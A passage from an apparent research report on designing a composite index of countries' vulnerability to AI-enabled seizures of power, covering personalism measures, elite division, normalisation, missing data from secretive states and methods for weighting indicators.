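| V-Dem neopatrimonialism | Both | 2025 | Depends on corruption and clientelism too | Depends on corruption and clientelism too |

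Index builders will probably have to update the party data themselves. Updating it for 27 countries is a small job, because eight of the ten items are facts about one person's career. Coding today's autocracies is harder, and neither of the older scores covers the years since Xi Jinping took power in China in 2012.

### What personalism predicts

The most relevant evidence concerns elected leaders who damage democracy. Frantz and colleagues counted a democracy as eroding if its V-Dem score was at least 10% below the level the leader had inherited. Between 1991 and 2020, democracies were eroding in 7.6% of the years under leaders who had created their own party, compared with 2.4% under other leaders. Democracy collapsed in 3.1% of the years under party creators and 0.9% under other leaders.

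Those raw figures exaggerate the effect, because young and weak democracies are more likely to elect such leaders and a single episode of erosion can last for years. When Frantz and her co-authors compared leaders within the same country, allowed for its starting level of democracy and stopped counting once erosion had begun, the yearly chance of erosion beginning still roughly doubled, from just over 1% at low personalism to about 2.2% at high personalism. However, all the cases of erosion come from only 27 leaders.

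They give three reasons for the link. Senior figures in a personalist party have little experience of acting together, so they struggle to resist the leader. The leader's appointees depend on him for their careers. And leaders who skipped the usual party apprenticeship may care less about democratic rules. The first two reasons concern how easily a seizure would succeed, which is what the index measures, but the third concerns whether the leader would try. The statistics can't separate these effects, so an indicator weighted to fit the results would partly measure leaders' ambition as well as countries' vulnerability.

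In dictatorships, personalism affects coup risk mainly through timing. Sumner and Gandhi note that dictators come to power with the support of elites who can also remove them, and that dictators who get through this early period are more likely to survive. A new ruler who has not yet consolidated power is therefore more exposed to a coup than his later score would suggest. Personalist dictatorships are also less likely to become democracies when they end, according to research that Frantz and her co-authors review, so a seizure that leads to one may be harder to undo.

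Frantz and her co-authors also found that when digital repression rose in a democracy, personalism rose the following year, while personalism didn't predict later digital repression. If this holds, an index should treat new tools for monitoring or censoring people as an early sign of personal rule. But the personalism score changes during a leader's term only through the two expert ratings, and a government that controls social media can more easily portray its leader as extraordinary. Part of the result may therefore come from overlap between the measures of digital repression and personalism.

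### Owners of wealth, media and AI

People outside government can also concentrate power, and the CORDA pilot has a component for elites. The easiest figure to obtain is the share of wealth that the richest people own. *The Correlates of Democratic Backslides*, a dataset that joins 11 databases by country and year, takes its inequality figures from the World Inequality Database. But wealth shares measure a society's inequality much better than they measure how few people could seize its government. For example, the richest 1% of Portuguese adults are roughly 90,000 people, who are very unlikely to organise anything together.

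Market concentration is more relevant, and the effective-number formula for armed forces works for companies too. But it does not show who controls each company. A founder might hold 15% of the shares but 60% of the votes, so nobody can overrule him, while a firm of the same size with thousands of small shareholders and a strong board can dismiss its chief executive.

| Indicator | What exists across countries | What experts would have to judge |
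|---|---|---|
| Wealth share of the richest | Estimates for most countries | Very little |
| Concentration of AI and cloud suppliers | Market shares, with many gaps | Which firms share an owner or an underlying model |
| Media ownership | Company registers, where they are public | Who decides what the outlets report |
| Control of AI companies | Filings by listed companies | Who could overrule the head of a private one |
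| Overlap between owners and the executive | Lists of ministers | Their business, family and financial ties |

The overlap between owners and the executive is the most useful of these, because separate scores for countries and companies miss a president and a chief executive who act together. Coders could use a scale from 0 to 3:

- 0 if no major owner of media or AI firms has close ties to the head of government
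- 1 if one is a close relative or a leading donor
- 2 if one holds a government post while keeping control of the business
- 3 if the head of government is the owner.

The United States would have scored 2 because Elon Musk controlled the AI company xAI while working for the White House in early 2025. Italy would have scored 3 under Silvio Berlusconi, who founded his own party and owned the country's largest private television group while he was prime minister. Italy remained a democracy, so a high score should raise a country's vulnerability rating but not determine it.

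### Whether divided elites protect a country

Researchers disagree about whether distrust among a country's business leaders, generals and party bosses makes a seizure of power easier or harder. The answer determines whether an indicator of elite division should raise or lower the country's vulnerability score.

One view is that several strong groups keep one another and the ruler in check. Boix and Svolik (2009) argue that a dictator shares power only while his allies can credibly threaten to rebel, and abandons power-sharing institutions when the balance of power shifts markedly in his favour.

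Kaire (2022), in *Can't coalesce, can't constrain*, objects that powerful elites can't restrain a ruler if they can't agree. His measure for 204 autocracies from 1946 to 2017 is

*elite collective action = power-sharing + cohesion × power-sharing*

with power-sharing and cohesion each running from 0 to 1. Elites with a lot of power (0.8) and little cohesion (0.2) score 0.96. Elites with much less power (0.5) who are almost united (0.9) score 0.95. Power-sharing and cohesion correlated at only 0.23, so neither can stand in for the other.

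Kaire's main example is Mexico, where reforms in 1977 and 1983 brought opposition parties and local leaders into the regime. He argues that presidents then found it easier to sideline powerful unions because their rivals could no longer unite. His measure also predicted repression better than either of the two older personalism scores, but it covers only autocracies and has not been tested on seizures of power.

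Division can also make people afraid of losing to the other side. Klasnja, Hollyer and Titiunik (2023) argue that a party becomes less willing to discipline a charismatic leader as its ideological distance from its opponents grows, because disciplining him could hand those opponents the election. Rivals may also act against a leader first. According to Frantz and her co-authors, the military helped opposition politicians oust President Evo Morales in Bolivia in 2019, partly because he had run again after courts set aside the term limits.

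| View | Effect of division on vulnerability to the leader in office | Effect on vulnerability to officers or company leaders |
|---|---|---|
| Rival groups check one another | Lowers it | Lowers it |
| Divided elites can't act together | Raises it | Lowers it: a plot needs cooperation too |
| Polarised elites fear each other's rule | Raises it: the leader's party protects him | Raises it if part of the elite would welcome the seizure |

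A motive to strike first makes an attempt more likely but doesn't by itself make the attempt more likely to succeed, so strictly speaking the motive belongs outside the index.

The first two views may both be right, depending on whether one group can stop a seizure alone. Suppose there are three groups, and each would resist with probability 0.5. If any one of them can stop the seizure and they decide independently, the chance of stopping it is

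*1 − 0.5³ ≈ 0.88*

but if all three must resist together, it is 0.5³, or about 0.13. If the groups were so united that they always made the same choice, the chance would be 0.5 in both cases. Unity therefore helps when resistance takes everyone and hurts when one group would be enough.

Coders should identify which groups could block a seizure on their own, and count division among elites as protective only where there are several such groups. They should record hostility between the groups separately, because two parties can be strong rivals without either thinking that the other's victory would be a disaster.

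An index that includes democracies should not copy Kaire's cohesion indicators. He counts independent courts, business groups and media as lowering cohesion, because they bring competing interests into the regime. That may be reasonable for a dictatorship, where the question is whether insiders can unite against the ruler, but in a democracy such as Portugal it would count an independent court as a weakness.

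## Putting unlike indicators on one scale

An index can't add gigawatts of computing power to a count of people who can reprogram police software, or add either to a V-Dem score between 0 and 1. Its builders first have to normalise the indicators, and their choice of method can change which countries look vulnerable.

Designers also have to make every indicator point the same way, so that a higher number always means more vulnerability. *The perfect composite index does not exist* (Mazziotta, 2024) describes two ways to flip an indicator that points the wrong way. One is to subtract each value from the highest, which preserves the distances between countries. The other is to divide 1 by each value, which changes them. Suppose that in three countries, one, two and forty people must agree before anyone can change the police software. Subtraction gives 39, 38 and 0, so requiring a second person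 barely lowers the score. Division gives 1, 0.5 and 0.025, so requiring a second person halves it. Division seems more accurate here, because with two people required, nobody can act alone.

### Five methods

In the table, x is a country's value on one indicator and n is the number of countries.

| Method | Formula | What one extreme value does |
|---|---|---|
| Min–max | (x − lowest) / (highest − lowest) | Sets the top of the scale and pushes everyone else towards 0 |
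| z-score | (x − mean) / standard deviation | Keeps a high score, and leaves the others bunched just below 0 |
| Rank | (position from the bottom − 1) / (n − 1) | Ends up one place above the next country, however large the gap |
| Distance to a fixed reference | x / reference | Scores far above 1 but doesn't affect the others |
| Categories | Points for each band of values | Gets the same score as every other country in the top band |

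Dividing an indicator by a reference value only works if zero means "none". The OECD handbook illustrates this with temperature, where 35°C is 90% of 39°C but the same two temperatures in Fahrenheit give 93%. Scores from item response models also have an arbitrary zero, so dividing Chávez's personalism score of 2.55 by Pérez's −1.34 gives a meaningless number.

Categories are easy to explain, but they exaggerate small differences across a cutoff and hide large ones within a category. In the handbook's example, which uses average years of schooling, Canada has 11.6 years and gets 80 points, while Sweden, with 11.4, and Finland, with 10, both get 60.

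Min–max can also exaggerate differences on an indicator that barely varies. In one of Mazziotta's examples, five places score between 9 and 10.5 on one indicator and between 3 and 11 on another, and min–max spreads both over the full range from 0 to 1. If all 27 countries in a pilot had nearly identical courts, min–max would still give one of them the worst possible score.

### Computing capacity

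Computing capacity is a poor measure of vulnerability because it doesn't record who controls the computers. But it is one of the few AI figures that researchers estimate for many countries, and it differs so much between them that it is hard to put on a common scale. In *AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization* (2026), Xie, Bistline and colleagues searched public records on 9,946 data centres and identified 13.8 gigawatts of AI capacity worldwide in 2024, including 9.2 in the United States. For 2030 they project 35.3 gigawatts in the United States, 2.5 in China and 1.4 in the United Kingdom. The Chinese figure is probably too low, since it depends on public evidence.

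The next table adds two invented smaller countries, D and E, to those three projections.

| Country | Gigawatts | Min–max, raw | Min–max, logarithm | z-score, raw | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 35.3 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| China | 2.5 | 0.07 | 0.68 | −0.39 | 0.75 |
| United Kingdom | 1.4 | 0.04 | 0.60 | −0.47 | 0.50 |
| D | 0.1 | 0.003 | 0.28 | −0.56 | 0.25 |
| E | 0.01 | 0 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |

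The United Kingdom has 140 times E's capacity but scores only 0.04 higher on the raw min–max scale. The indicator does little more than separate the United States from the other countries, so it would hardly affect their order, even with a large weight in the final index. The z-scores have the same weakness.

Taking the logarithm first spreads the countries out. For China, the calculation is

*(log 2.5 − log 0.01) / (log 35.3 − log 0.01) ≈ 2.40 / 3.55 ≈ 0.68*

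with logarithms to base 10. But the logarithmic scale is sensitive to the smallest country. If E had 0.001 gigawatts and not 0.01, the United Kingdom's score would rise from 0.60 to 0.69. A country with no capacity at all has no logarithm, so the builders would also need a floor, such as counting everything below 10 megawatts as 10.

Choosing between raw and logarithmic values means choosing an assumption about how danger grows. On a raw scale, each extra gigawatt adds the same danger, while on a logarithmic scale each doubling does. E's growth from 10 to 20 megawatts would then count as much as American growth from 35 to 70 gigawatts. Both assumptions are doubtful. The earlier calculation with 50 plotters suggests a third pattern, in which the danger stays low until AI can do most of the work of a seizure and then rises steeply. To use that pattern, the builders would have to estimate how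 much computing a seizure needs, an amount that would fall as AI became more efficient.

A logarithmic scale is probably the best default, because it at least distinguishes between the smaller countries. The index's builders should check whether their results hold on the raw scale and with a threshold.

The index's designers could also trim extreme values. The OECD handbook describes how the Environmental Sustainability Index lowers any value above the 97.5th percentile to that level. With 27 countries, this would typically remove about two-thirds of the gap between the first country and the second. Trimming is a sensible precaution against data errors, but the American lead is real, and it is a main reason other countries import risk from the United States.

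The OECD handbook also recommends scaling by population or a similar measure when comparing large and small countries. The 2030 capacity projections come to roughly 100 watts per person in the United States, 20 in the United Kingdom and 2 in China, which puts the United Kingdom ahead of China. Capacity per person seems the better measure if the worry is a leader monitoring his own population, but total capacity is better for judging whether a company or government could pull ahead of the rest of the world.

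### Fixed and relative reference points

Min–max scaling, z-scores and ranks all score each country relative to the others. This is a serious flaw in a measure of danger, since AI could make every country more vulnerable at once and the scores might not rise.

Suppose the indicator is the share of a country's autonomous weapons that one person can direct alone. It is 10% in the best country, 20% in Portugal and 50% in the worst. Portugal's min–max score is

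*(20 − 10) / (50 − 10) = 0.25*

A few years later the best country is still at 10%, Portugal has risen to 30% and the worst country has reached 100%. Portugal's score is now

*(30 − 10) / (100 − 10) ≈ 0.22*

so it appears to have improved, although one person now controls half as many weapons again. With fixed limits of 0% and 100%, its score would have risen from 0.20 to 0.30.

Growth in computing creates the same illusion. Emberson estimates in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that the world's total has grown by a factor of about 3.3 a year since 2022. At that rate, a country that tripled its capacity in a year would still lose about 9% of its share of the world total.

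Fixed limits are easy to set for a percentage but much harder for computing, which has no natural maximum. If the builders had set the maximum at the American level in 2024, the projected American figure for 2030 would be almost four times as high. They could cap the score at 1, but the index would then miss any growth above the maximum.

A compromise is to rank each country's yearly value against those of all countries in all years. *Maritime Connectivity Vulnerability Index* (Bouka and Moulaye Ismail, 2026) does this for shipping links in 185 economies from 2006 to 2025, ranking all 3,476 yearly observations together. Average vulnerability in the index fell by 4.2% over the period, a change that separate yearly rankings would have hidden. The method suits indicators that change slowly. With AI capacity, the newest values would take most of the top ranks each year and push down the scores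 of earlier years, so past editions would keep changing.

A fixed threshold avoids this, but somebody has to justify it. Davidson's view that a takeover could succeed with 10% of military systems loyal to the leader suggests one:

*score = share that one person can direct / 10%, up to a maximum of 1*

All three countries in the example would then score 1 in both years. If Davidson is right, those scores are correct but useless for ranking the countries. If the true threshold is 40%, they are badly wrong. The builders should publish scores for several thresholds and say which argument supports each. They may also need different thresholds for different regimes, since *AI-amplified democratic backsliding* cites unpublished work suggesting that authoritarian states become dangerous at a lower level of AI capability.

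### Level and change

A country's own past is another possible reference point. The formula is a z-score within one country:

*change score = (this year's value − the country's past average) / the standard deviation of its past values*

Suppose one country usually scores about 70 out of 100 for vulnerability, with a standard deviation of 5, and now scores 71. Another usually scores 20, with a standard deviation of 2, and now scores 27. Dividing each rise by the country's standard deviation gives change scores of 0.2 and 3.5. The first country is still much easier to take over, but the second has worsened sharply by its own standards. A coup model in LSE's *Can We Predict Which Countries Are Most at Risk of a Coup?* flagged Haiti this way in 2024, when the country's estimated risk was modest but far above its norm.

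The index measures how easily a seizure would succeed now, so its main score should be the current level of vulnerability, with the change shown beside it as a warning. A ranking by change alone would make a long-established dictatorship look safe because nothing there is getting worse. It would also exaggerate tiny shifts in very stable countries, where they amount to many standard deviations. And it would miss a slow rise in vulnerability, because each bad year raises the average that the next year is compared with.

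The change score works better for courts and elections, which have decades of data, than for AI indicators, which may have two or three years. Better data collection can also look like real change. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) reports that China's share of the world's AI supercomputer performance rose from about 20% at the start of 2019 to 40% at the start of 2022 and was around 15% in March 2025. The study does not establish whether the rise was real or came from gaps in the data.

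### Missing data and secrecy

Estimates of China's share of the world's AI computing power differ enormously, depending partly on what they count:

- Just over 5% counts the AI chips that Chinese companies own and leaves out smuggled ones, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Epoch AI is a research group that tracks AI trends.
- About 10% counts where chips have ended up since 2022, including those China makes itself, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*.
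- Around 15% is the supercomputer figure for March 2025. Epoch AI estimates that its public dataset of such machines covered only 10–20% of the world total at that time.
- 39% comes from a white paper by the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, which *Modeling AI-Driven Production and Competitiveness* (2025) cites. The white paper puts the United States at 31%.

Smuggled chips could make up about a third of China's total, by Epoch AI's median estimate, but its estimates range from 290,000 to 1.6 million top-end chips. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats the Chinese figures it uses as lower bounds, partly because China's computing infrastructure is opaque.

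Statisticians distinguish three kinds of missing data. Some values are missing by chance. Others are missing for reasons that other data explain, as when poorer countries have smaller statistical offices. Still others are missing because of the value itself, as when rich households refuse to report their income. Secretive states probably produce many gaps of the third kind, since a government that lets one person control its surveillance software has a good reason not to publish the access records. The OECD handbook warns that no statistical test can detect such gaps, and most methods for filling gaps assume they don't exist.

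To compare the possible responses, suppose two countries both have true values of 20, 30, 70 and 80 out of 100 on four indicators, where higher is worse. The open country publishes all four and scores 50, while the secretive one publishes only the first two.

| What the builders do about the two blanks | Secretive country's score |
|---|---|
| Drop the country | None |
| Fill them with other countries' averages, say 40 and 50 | 35 |
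| Average the two values that exist | 25 |
| Fill them with the worst value, 100 | 62.5 |

Averaging only the available indicators halves the secretive country's score, which rewards concealment. The CORDA pilot does something similar, since it weights an indicator only where a country has data for it, though it also applies a 30% threshold for missing data. Such a limit helps only partly, because a country with ten indicators could still hide its worst three if the rule tolerated 30% missing values.

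Dropping a country with missing data avoids giving it a false score, but the index would then leave out some of the places that matter most. Filling the gaps with averages assumes that secretive countries resemble open ones. Multiple imputation is more careful because it fills each gap with several plausible values to show the uncertainty, but if those values all come from open countries, they will all be too low.

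Filling blanks with the worst value, 100, gives governments a reason to publish, because any lower real figure would improve their score. It can also be unfair, since a poor country may never have collected the data and even democracies keep details of their weapons secret. Coders should record why each value is missing and fill in the worst value only when a government has the information and refuses to share it. For military and intelligence systems, they could ask whether a court or parliamentary committee can see the records, which a government can allow without making them public.

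For the other gaps, the builders should show the full range. If the secretive country's two blanks could be anything from 0 to 100, its score lies between 12.5 and 62.5. A range that wide is hard to rank, and journalists may use the midpoint, 37.5, which still makes the country look safer than its open twin.

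## Choosing the weights

After putting the indicators on a common scale, the index's builders have to decide how much each one counts. Usually they multiply each indicator by a weight and add up the results. An indicator's weight can differ a great deal from its effect on the scores, though readers naturally take the weights to show what matters most.

### Stated weight and actual influence

Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2011), in *Ratings and rankings*, measured how much each indicator influences the scores in six indices, including the Human Development Index. They used the correlation ratio:

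*influence of x = V[E(y | x)] / V(y)*

Here y is the index score, E(y | x) is the average score of countries with a given value of indicator x, and V is the variance, a measure of spread. The ratio is close to 1 if x nearly determines a country's score, and 0 if the average score is the same for every value of x. When the relationship between x and y is linear, the ratio equals their squared correlation.

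Take an index that gives equal weight to three indicators with the same spread. One measures AI control concentration, and the other two measure how weak the courts and the parliament are. Weak courts and weak parliaments tend to go together, so let those two correlate at 0.9, and let the AI indicator be unrelated to both. The variance of the sum is 3 + 2 × 0.9 = 4.8, and the influences are

*AI control: 1² / 4.8 ≈ 0.21*

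*courts, and likewise parliament: (1 + 0.9)² / 4.8 ≈ 0.75*

The figures add up to more than 1 because the court and parliament indicators contain much of the same information. The AI indicator has a third of the weight, but less than a third of the influence of either democracy indicator. Its influence is even lower if it tends to be high where democracy is strong, as computing capacity probably is. With a correlation of −0.3 between the AI indicator and each of the others, its influence falls to about 0.04.

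The imbalance could be larger in an index with many indicators. Giving equal weight to each of the CORDA pilot's 88 democracy indicators and 29 AI indicators would put 25% of the weight on AI. But if, hypothetically, the democracy indicators correlated with one another at 0.5 on average, the AI indicators at only 0.1, and the two groups not at all, AI would account for less than 3% of the variation in scores, and the index would in practice measure democracy.

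Published indices have the same problem. In the 2009 Human Development Index, life expectancy had three times the weight of school enrolment, yet Paruolo and colleagues found that the two had almost the same influence on the index (0.80 and 0.81). They also looked for weights that would give each indicator its stated importance, but in four of the five indices they tried, no set of positive weights could do so.

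*Weights and importance in composite indicators* (Becker, Saisana and colleagues, 2017) shows that giving each component its intended influence can require a negative weight. The Resource Governance Index rates how openly 58 countries run their oil, gas and mining industries. Its builders gave reporting practices a weight of 0.4 and each of the other three components 0.2. Reporting practices had about 30% of the total influence, and safeguards had about 28% despite having half the weight. Achieving the intended balance required a weight of 1.30 for reporting practices and −0.46 for safeguards, so better safeguards would lower a country's score.

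Becker and colleagues also separate the influence an indicator has by itself from the influence it gets through its correlations with others. They predict the indicator from the others, keep only the part they can't predict, and measure how much that part affects the index. In the three-indicator example, only about 0.04 of the courts' 0.75 is their own, while all of the AI indicator's 0.21 is its own.

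### Correcting for overlap

*Purely analytic composites* (Beauducel and Kock, 2026) gives an exact correction, which multiplies the intended weights by the inverse of the indicators' correlation matrix. Each indicator's correlation with the index is then proportional to its intended weight. In the example, the AI indicator would get 49% of the weight and the other two 26% each (with rounding), and all three would have an influence of 0.49.

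With 117 indicators and 27 countries, the correlation matrix has no inverse, so builders would have to apply the correction to a handful of components rather than to all the indicators at once. The weights would also change whenever a country joined the index.

A more basic objection is that a component's influence depends on how much the countries in the index differ on it, which may not reflect how much it contributes to their vulnerability. If one minister controlled the police software in every country, the indicator for it would have no influence, although it might record the greatest danger everywhere. Overlap can also be legitimate, since a country whose courts and parliament are both weak has lost two separate safeguards. Builders should therefore publish each component's influence beside its weight and investigate large gaps, without trying to make the two match exactly.

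### Equal weights

Many well-known indices, including the Human Development Index, use equal weights, which are easy to explain and seem neutral. Choosing equal weights still involves several judgements that index builders rarely state.

The most obvious problem with weighting indicators equally is that a topic gains weight by having more of them. *Nation-based peer assessment of Europe's Sustainable Development Goal performance* describes an index in which 57 of 166 equally weighted indicators concern the environment, which therefore has 34% of the total weight. Splitting an indicator in two nearly doubles its weight. In a power-seizure index, equal weighting would favour the topics with the most data. Courts would get a large share because V-Dem publishes many ratings of them, and access to AI systems would get a small one because nobody collects the figures.

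Builders can avoid this by weighting components equally and dividing each component's weight among its indicators. But then a component's weight depends on how many components there are. With one component for AI and three for politics, AI gets 25% of the weight. Merging two of the political components, the armed forces and personal rule, would raise AI's share to 33%.

The effect of equal weights also depends on how the indicators are scaled. Min–max scaling stretches even small differences over the full range, so a minor gap in quality between good courts could count as much as a huge gap in control over military AI.

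### Weights from the data

Several methods calculate weights from the indicator data alone, without any judgement about how important each indicator is. These methods produce very different weights, though index builders sometimes call the weights objective.

Principal component analysis finds the weighted sum of indicators that varies most across countries. It gives high weights to indicators that move together and a low weight to one that moves alone. Kovacic's *Step 5*, a set of training slides from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, shows this with the European Skills Index. Skills matching, the component least related to the others, already had the least influence under equal weights, with a squared correlation with the index of 0.41. Principal component analysis cut its weight from 33% to 23% and its squared correlation to 0.27.

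A method called CRITIC does the opposite. It multiplies an indicator's standard deviation by the sum of (1 − its correlation with each other indicator), so an indicator that moves alone gains weight. The *2025 Southeast Asia Eleven Nations Influence Index Report* (2025), which avoids expert scoring altogether, uses CRITIC as one of its methods. In the three-indicator example, the weights would be:

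| Method | AI control | Courts | Parliament |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Principal components | 0% | 50% | 50% |
| CRITIC | 48% | 26% | 26% |
| Beauducel and Kock's correction, for equal influence | 49% | 26% | 26% |

The AI indicator gets either none of the weight or almost half of it, even though the data and what is known about power seizures are the same in both cases.

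The same Southeast Asian index also uses entropy weights, which favour indicators with very uneven values. Computing capacity is an extreme case. Suppose an index of the five countries in the earlier table, from the United States to the invented country E, had only two indicators, computing capacity and one with evenly spaced values. Computing capacity would get about 79% of the weight on the raw min–max scale and 48% on the logarithmic one. The decision to take logarithms would therefore largely determine how much AI counts in the index.

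Benefit-of-the-doubt weighting gives each country the weights that make it look best. This has some appeal when governments have different priorities, since health can count for more in a country that spends on health rather than roads, but it is a poor way to measure danger. Without limits on the weights, a country that is the safest in the sample on even one indicator gets a perfect score, so a dictatorship with the best coup-proofing could be rated perfectly safe. The reverse method, which gives each country its least favourable weights, at least resembles how a plotter looks for the weakest safeguard.

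A compromise is to let experts set a minimum and maximum weight for each indicator and let an algorithm choose within those limits. *The Use of Information Entropy and Expert Opinion* proposes this, using an algorithm that spreads countries' scores as widely as possible. The limits would prevent absurd results, but wide gaps between countries make a ranking easier to read without making it more accurate.

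### Weights fitted to past coups

The index's builders can tie the weights to real events by using data on past coups. Researchers estimate how strongly each indicator predicts coups, and the builders use those estimates as weights.

Master's students developed the LSE coup model that flagged Haiti, using data on 150 countries from 1980 to 2024. One of their models estimated how much each variable contributed to a country's risk, and another compared the country with similar past cases. In nine of the ten cases most similar to Burkina Faso in 2022, the country later had a coup.

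Four variables stood out:

- Military influence in government was more than six times as important as the next variable.
- A coup in the previous five years went with a predicted risk about 10 percentage points higher.
- Stronger judicial constraints on the executive went with a higher risk of a coup.
- Declines in electoral democracy also went with a higher risk, especially in regimes between full democracy and autocracy.

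Economic growth, inflation and poverty were fairly weak predictors by themselves.

The result for judges is surprising. The students suggest that rulers use the courts as a weapon where power is concentrated. This doesn't quite fit, because a good measure of judicial constraints should give captured courts a low score. Rulers who have crushed the courts may also have usually brought the army under control, making it harder for officers to remove them. Either way, the weight would have the wrong sign for executive takeovers. Weights fitted this way would have counted the weakening of American judicial constraints in 2025 as an improvement.

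The students' models missed the storming of the US Capitol in January 2021 and of Brazil's government buildings in January 2023. The students say a model built on structural conditions can't detect crises that grow out of rhetoric or the gradual misuse of institutions. But the registry of coups they used, from the University of Illinois, includes the American case. The Cline Center's *It Was an Attempted Auto-Coup* (2022) explains that its researchers classed it as both an attempted self-coup and an attempted coup by dissidents outside the government.

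Brazil is more debatable, since Powell and Ben Hammou argue in *Brazil's 8 January insurrection* that calling for a coup is different from attempting one. Unlikely events sometimes happen, so one missed case doesn't prove that the model's estimate for the United States was too low. But it does suggest that a model trained mostly on military coups is of little use for estimating the risk of executive takeovers in rich democracies.

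Other researchers would also arrive at different weights. Gassebner, Gutmann and Voigt (2016), in *When to Expect a Coup D'État?*, tested 66 proposed causes of coups in more than three million regressions, using monthly data on 164 countries from 1952 to 2011. Slow economic growth, previous coups and other political violence were the most robust predictors. Of these, only previous coups also stand out in the other study, where growth is a weak predictor.

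Fitted weights also mix vulnerability with motive. Gassebner and colleagues describe a plotter's expected payoff as

*p × B + (1 − p) × C*

where p is the chance of success, B is the payoff from a successful coup and C is the payoff from a failed one, usually a heavy loss. They study whether coup attempts happen, which depends on all three terms, but the index is meant to measure only p. Oil wealth could get a large weight because it makes power more worth having, even if it does nothing to make power easier to take. Fitting the weights to the outcomes of attempts would be closer to the purpose, though it leaves far fewer cases to learn from.

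Weights fitted only to past coups would give the AI indicators no weight, because none of those coups was AI-enabled. The fitted weights on political indicators might also become outdated. Military influence in government matters partly because officers command people who will follow them, and it may matter less once a prime minister can direct armed drones without officers.

### Asking experts

The relative weights of AI and politics therefore have to come from human judgement. The simplest method is budget allocation, in which each expert divides 100 points among the components and the builders average the answers. Kovacic advises against asking about more than ten items at once, because people start to contradict themselves.

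Index developers rarely use the average of the experts' weights unchanged. For a European index of cultural and creative cities, three groups of experts gave cultural vibrancy 40, 50 and 40 points and the creative economy 35, 30 and 40. The averages were about 43 and 35, but the final weights were 40 and 40. Averages can also hide disagreement. On a tool for assessing poverty, Indian experts broadly agreed with those from the rest of the world, but Chinese experts had very different views on ten of the subcomponents.

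Pairwise comparison, also called the analytic hierarchy process, asks which of two components matters more and by how much, on a scale from 1 to 9. Suppose an expert says that executive constraints matter three times as much as AI control, AI control five times as much as elite concentration, and executive constraints seven times as much as elite concentration. For each component, the builders multiply its three ratios, including a 1 for itself, and take the cube root. For AI control this is

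*(1 × 1/3 × 5)^(1/3) ≈ 1.19*

and the other two come to 2.76 and 0.31. Dividing each by their total gives weights of about 28% for AI control, 65% for executive constraints and 7% for elites.

These answers are slightly inconsistent, because 3 × 5 is 15 and the expert said 7. The scale stops at 9, so the expert could not have answered 15. A standard test compares the inconsistency with that of random answers. The ratio here is about 0.06, and index builders usually accept anything up to 0.1. The test catches careless answers, but it can't detect wrong answers that are consistent with each other.

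The Delphi method, which the AI Power Disparity Index proposal recommends, surveys experts anonymously over several rounds and gives them feedback between rounds. This is useful for finding out why they disagree. For example, a coup scholar may not know what current AI can do until an AI researcher explains it. But experts who move towards the group's average may only be deferring to it, so their agreement is weak evidence that the weights are right.

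Cooke's method, named after the risk analyst Roger Cooke, gives more weight to experts who have shown that they can judge their own uncertainty. Each expert answers questions whose answers the organisers know, giving a low, a middle and a high value. The true answer should fall between the low and high values 90% of the time. With 20 questions, an expert gets the top calibration score of 1 if their ranges contain 18 of the answers, split evenly above and below the middle values. With 16 answers inside the ranges, the score is about 0.6, and with 10 it is about 0.0001. The organisers multiply this score by a measure of how narrow the ranges are, and usually give no weight to experts with very poor calibration.

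Good test questions are hard to find. The organisers could ask what share of recent coup attempts in Powell and Thyne's list succeeded, or how often a new model finished a simulated cyberattack. Coup scholars would probably do better on the first kind of question, and AI researchers on the second. Whose views count would then depend on the mix of questions, and no question with a known answer tests judgement about coups and AI together.

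A weight also has no true value that anyone could check, so it is better to ask for probabilities. The builders could describe imaginary countries and ask how many of 100 attempted executive takeovers would succeed in each:

| Imaginary country | Successes out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Good on everything | 5 |
| AI control as bad as possible, the rest good | 20 |
| Executive constraints as bad as possible, the rest good | 35 |
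| Both as bad as possible, the rest good | 70 |

With these invented answers, AI control adds 15 and executive constraints add 30, so their weights should be in the ratio 1 to 2. But a weighted sum would predict 5 + 15 + 30 = 50 for the last row, which doesn't match the answer there. If experts think the two dangers multiply each other, better weights won't fix the index, and its builders need a different formula for combining the components.

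### Who counts as an expert

Kovacic recommends experts who know a whole field over specialists in single indicators. Almost nobody knows the whole field this index covers, which ranges from machine learning to military politics. A panel would need to include AI researchers, coup scholars, constitutional lawyers and people who have worked in armies or government procurement.

The groups would probably disagree about AI. Researchers who watch models improve every few months may expect them to replace soldiers and officials soon, while coup scholars have seen many plots fail for mundane reasons, such as a general changing his mind. If AI researchers gave AI control 60 points out of 100 and coup scholars gave it 20, a panel of eight AI researchers and four coup scholars would average about 47, while a panel of four AI researchers and eight coup scholars would average about 33. The builders would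 therefore be setting the weight when they chose whom to invite.

The index's designers can reduce the problem by asking each group only what it knows. AI researchers could estimate how many people a seizure would still need, given the AI systems a country has. Coup scholars could estimate the chance that a plot needing that many people succeeds. Neither group could do the earlier calculation with 50 plotters alone, because it needs both kinds of knowledge.

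Some experts also have conflicts of interest. Employees of AI companies might underrate the danger from their employers, and officials might underrate the danger from governments. Builders should record experts' affiliations and fix the weights before anyone sees which countries benefit from them.

### What each method is fit for

| Method | Best use in this index |
|---|---|
| Equal weights | A baseline that shows how much the other weights change |
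| Principal components | Finding indicators that duplicate one another |
| CRITIC or entropy weights | Checking for overlap or extreme values, but not setting final weights |
| Benefit of the doubt | Little, except in reverse as a worst case for each country |
| Weights fitted to past coups | Political indicators in the score for military officers |
| Budget allocation | Quick weights for a few broad components |
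| Pairwise comparison | The same, with a check for contradictions |
| Delphi | Finding out why experts disagree |
| Cooke's method | Combining experts' probabilities, if good test questions exist |

The best available source for the relative weight of AI and political factors is probably experts' estimates of how likely an AI-enabled power seizure would be in imaginary countries. The builders should publish the AI researchers' and coup scholars' weights separately and show at which weights countries change places. If Portugal ranks as safer than France under both sets of weights, the disagreement between the groups doesn't affect that comparison, but if the order changes, the builders should report a tie.

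## Whether strong institutions can offset concentrated control of AI

A country may have independent courts and a strong parliament while a single minister can redirect all of its police software. Its vulnerability depends on whether the courts and parliament can offset the minister's control. An index's builders answer that question when they choose an aggregation rule, the formula that turns component scores into one score. If they take an average, for example, a good score for courts can offset a bad score for control of police software.

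### What each rule implies

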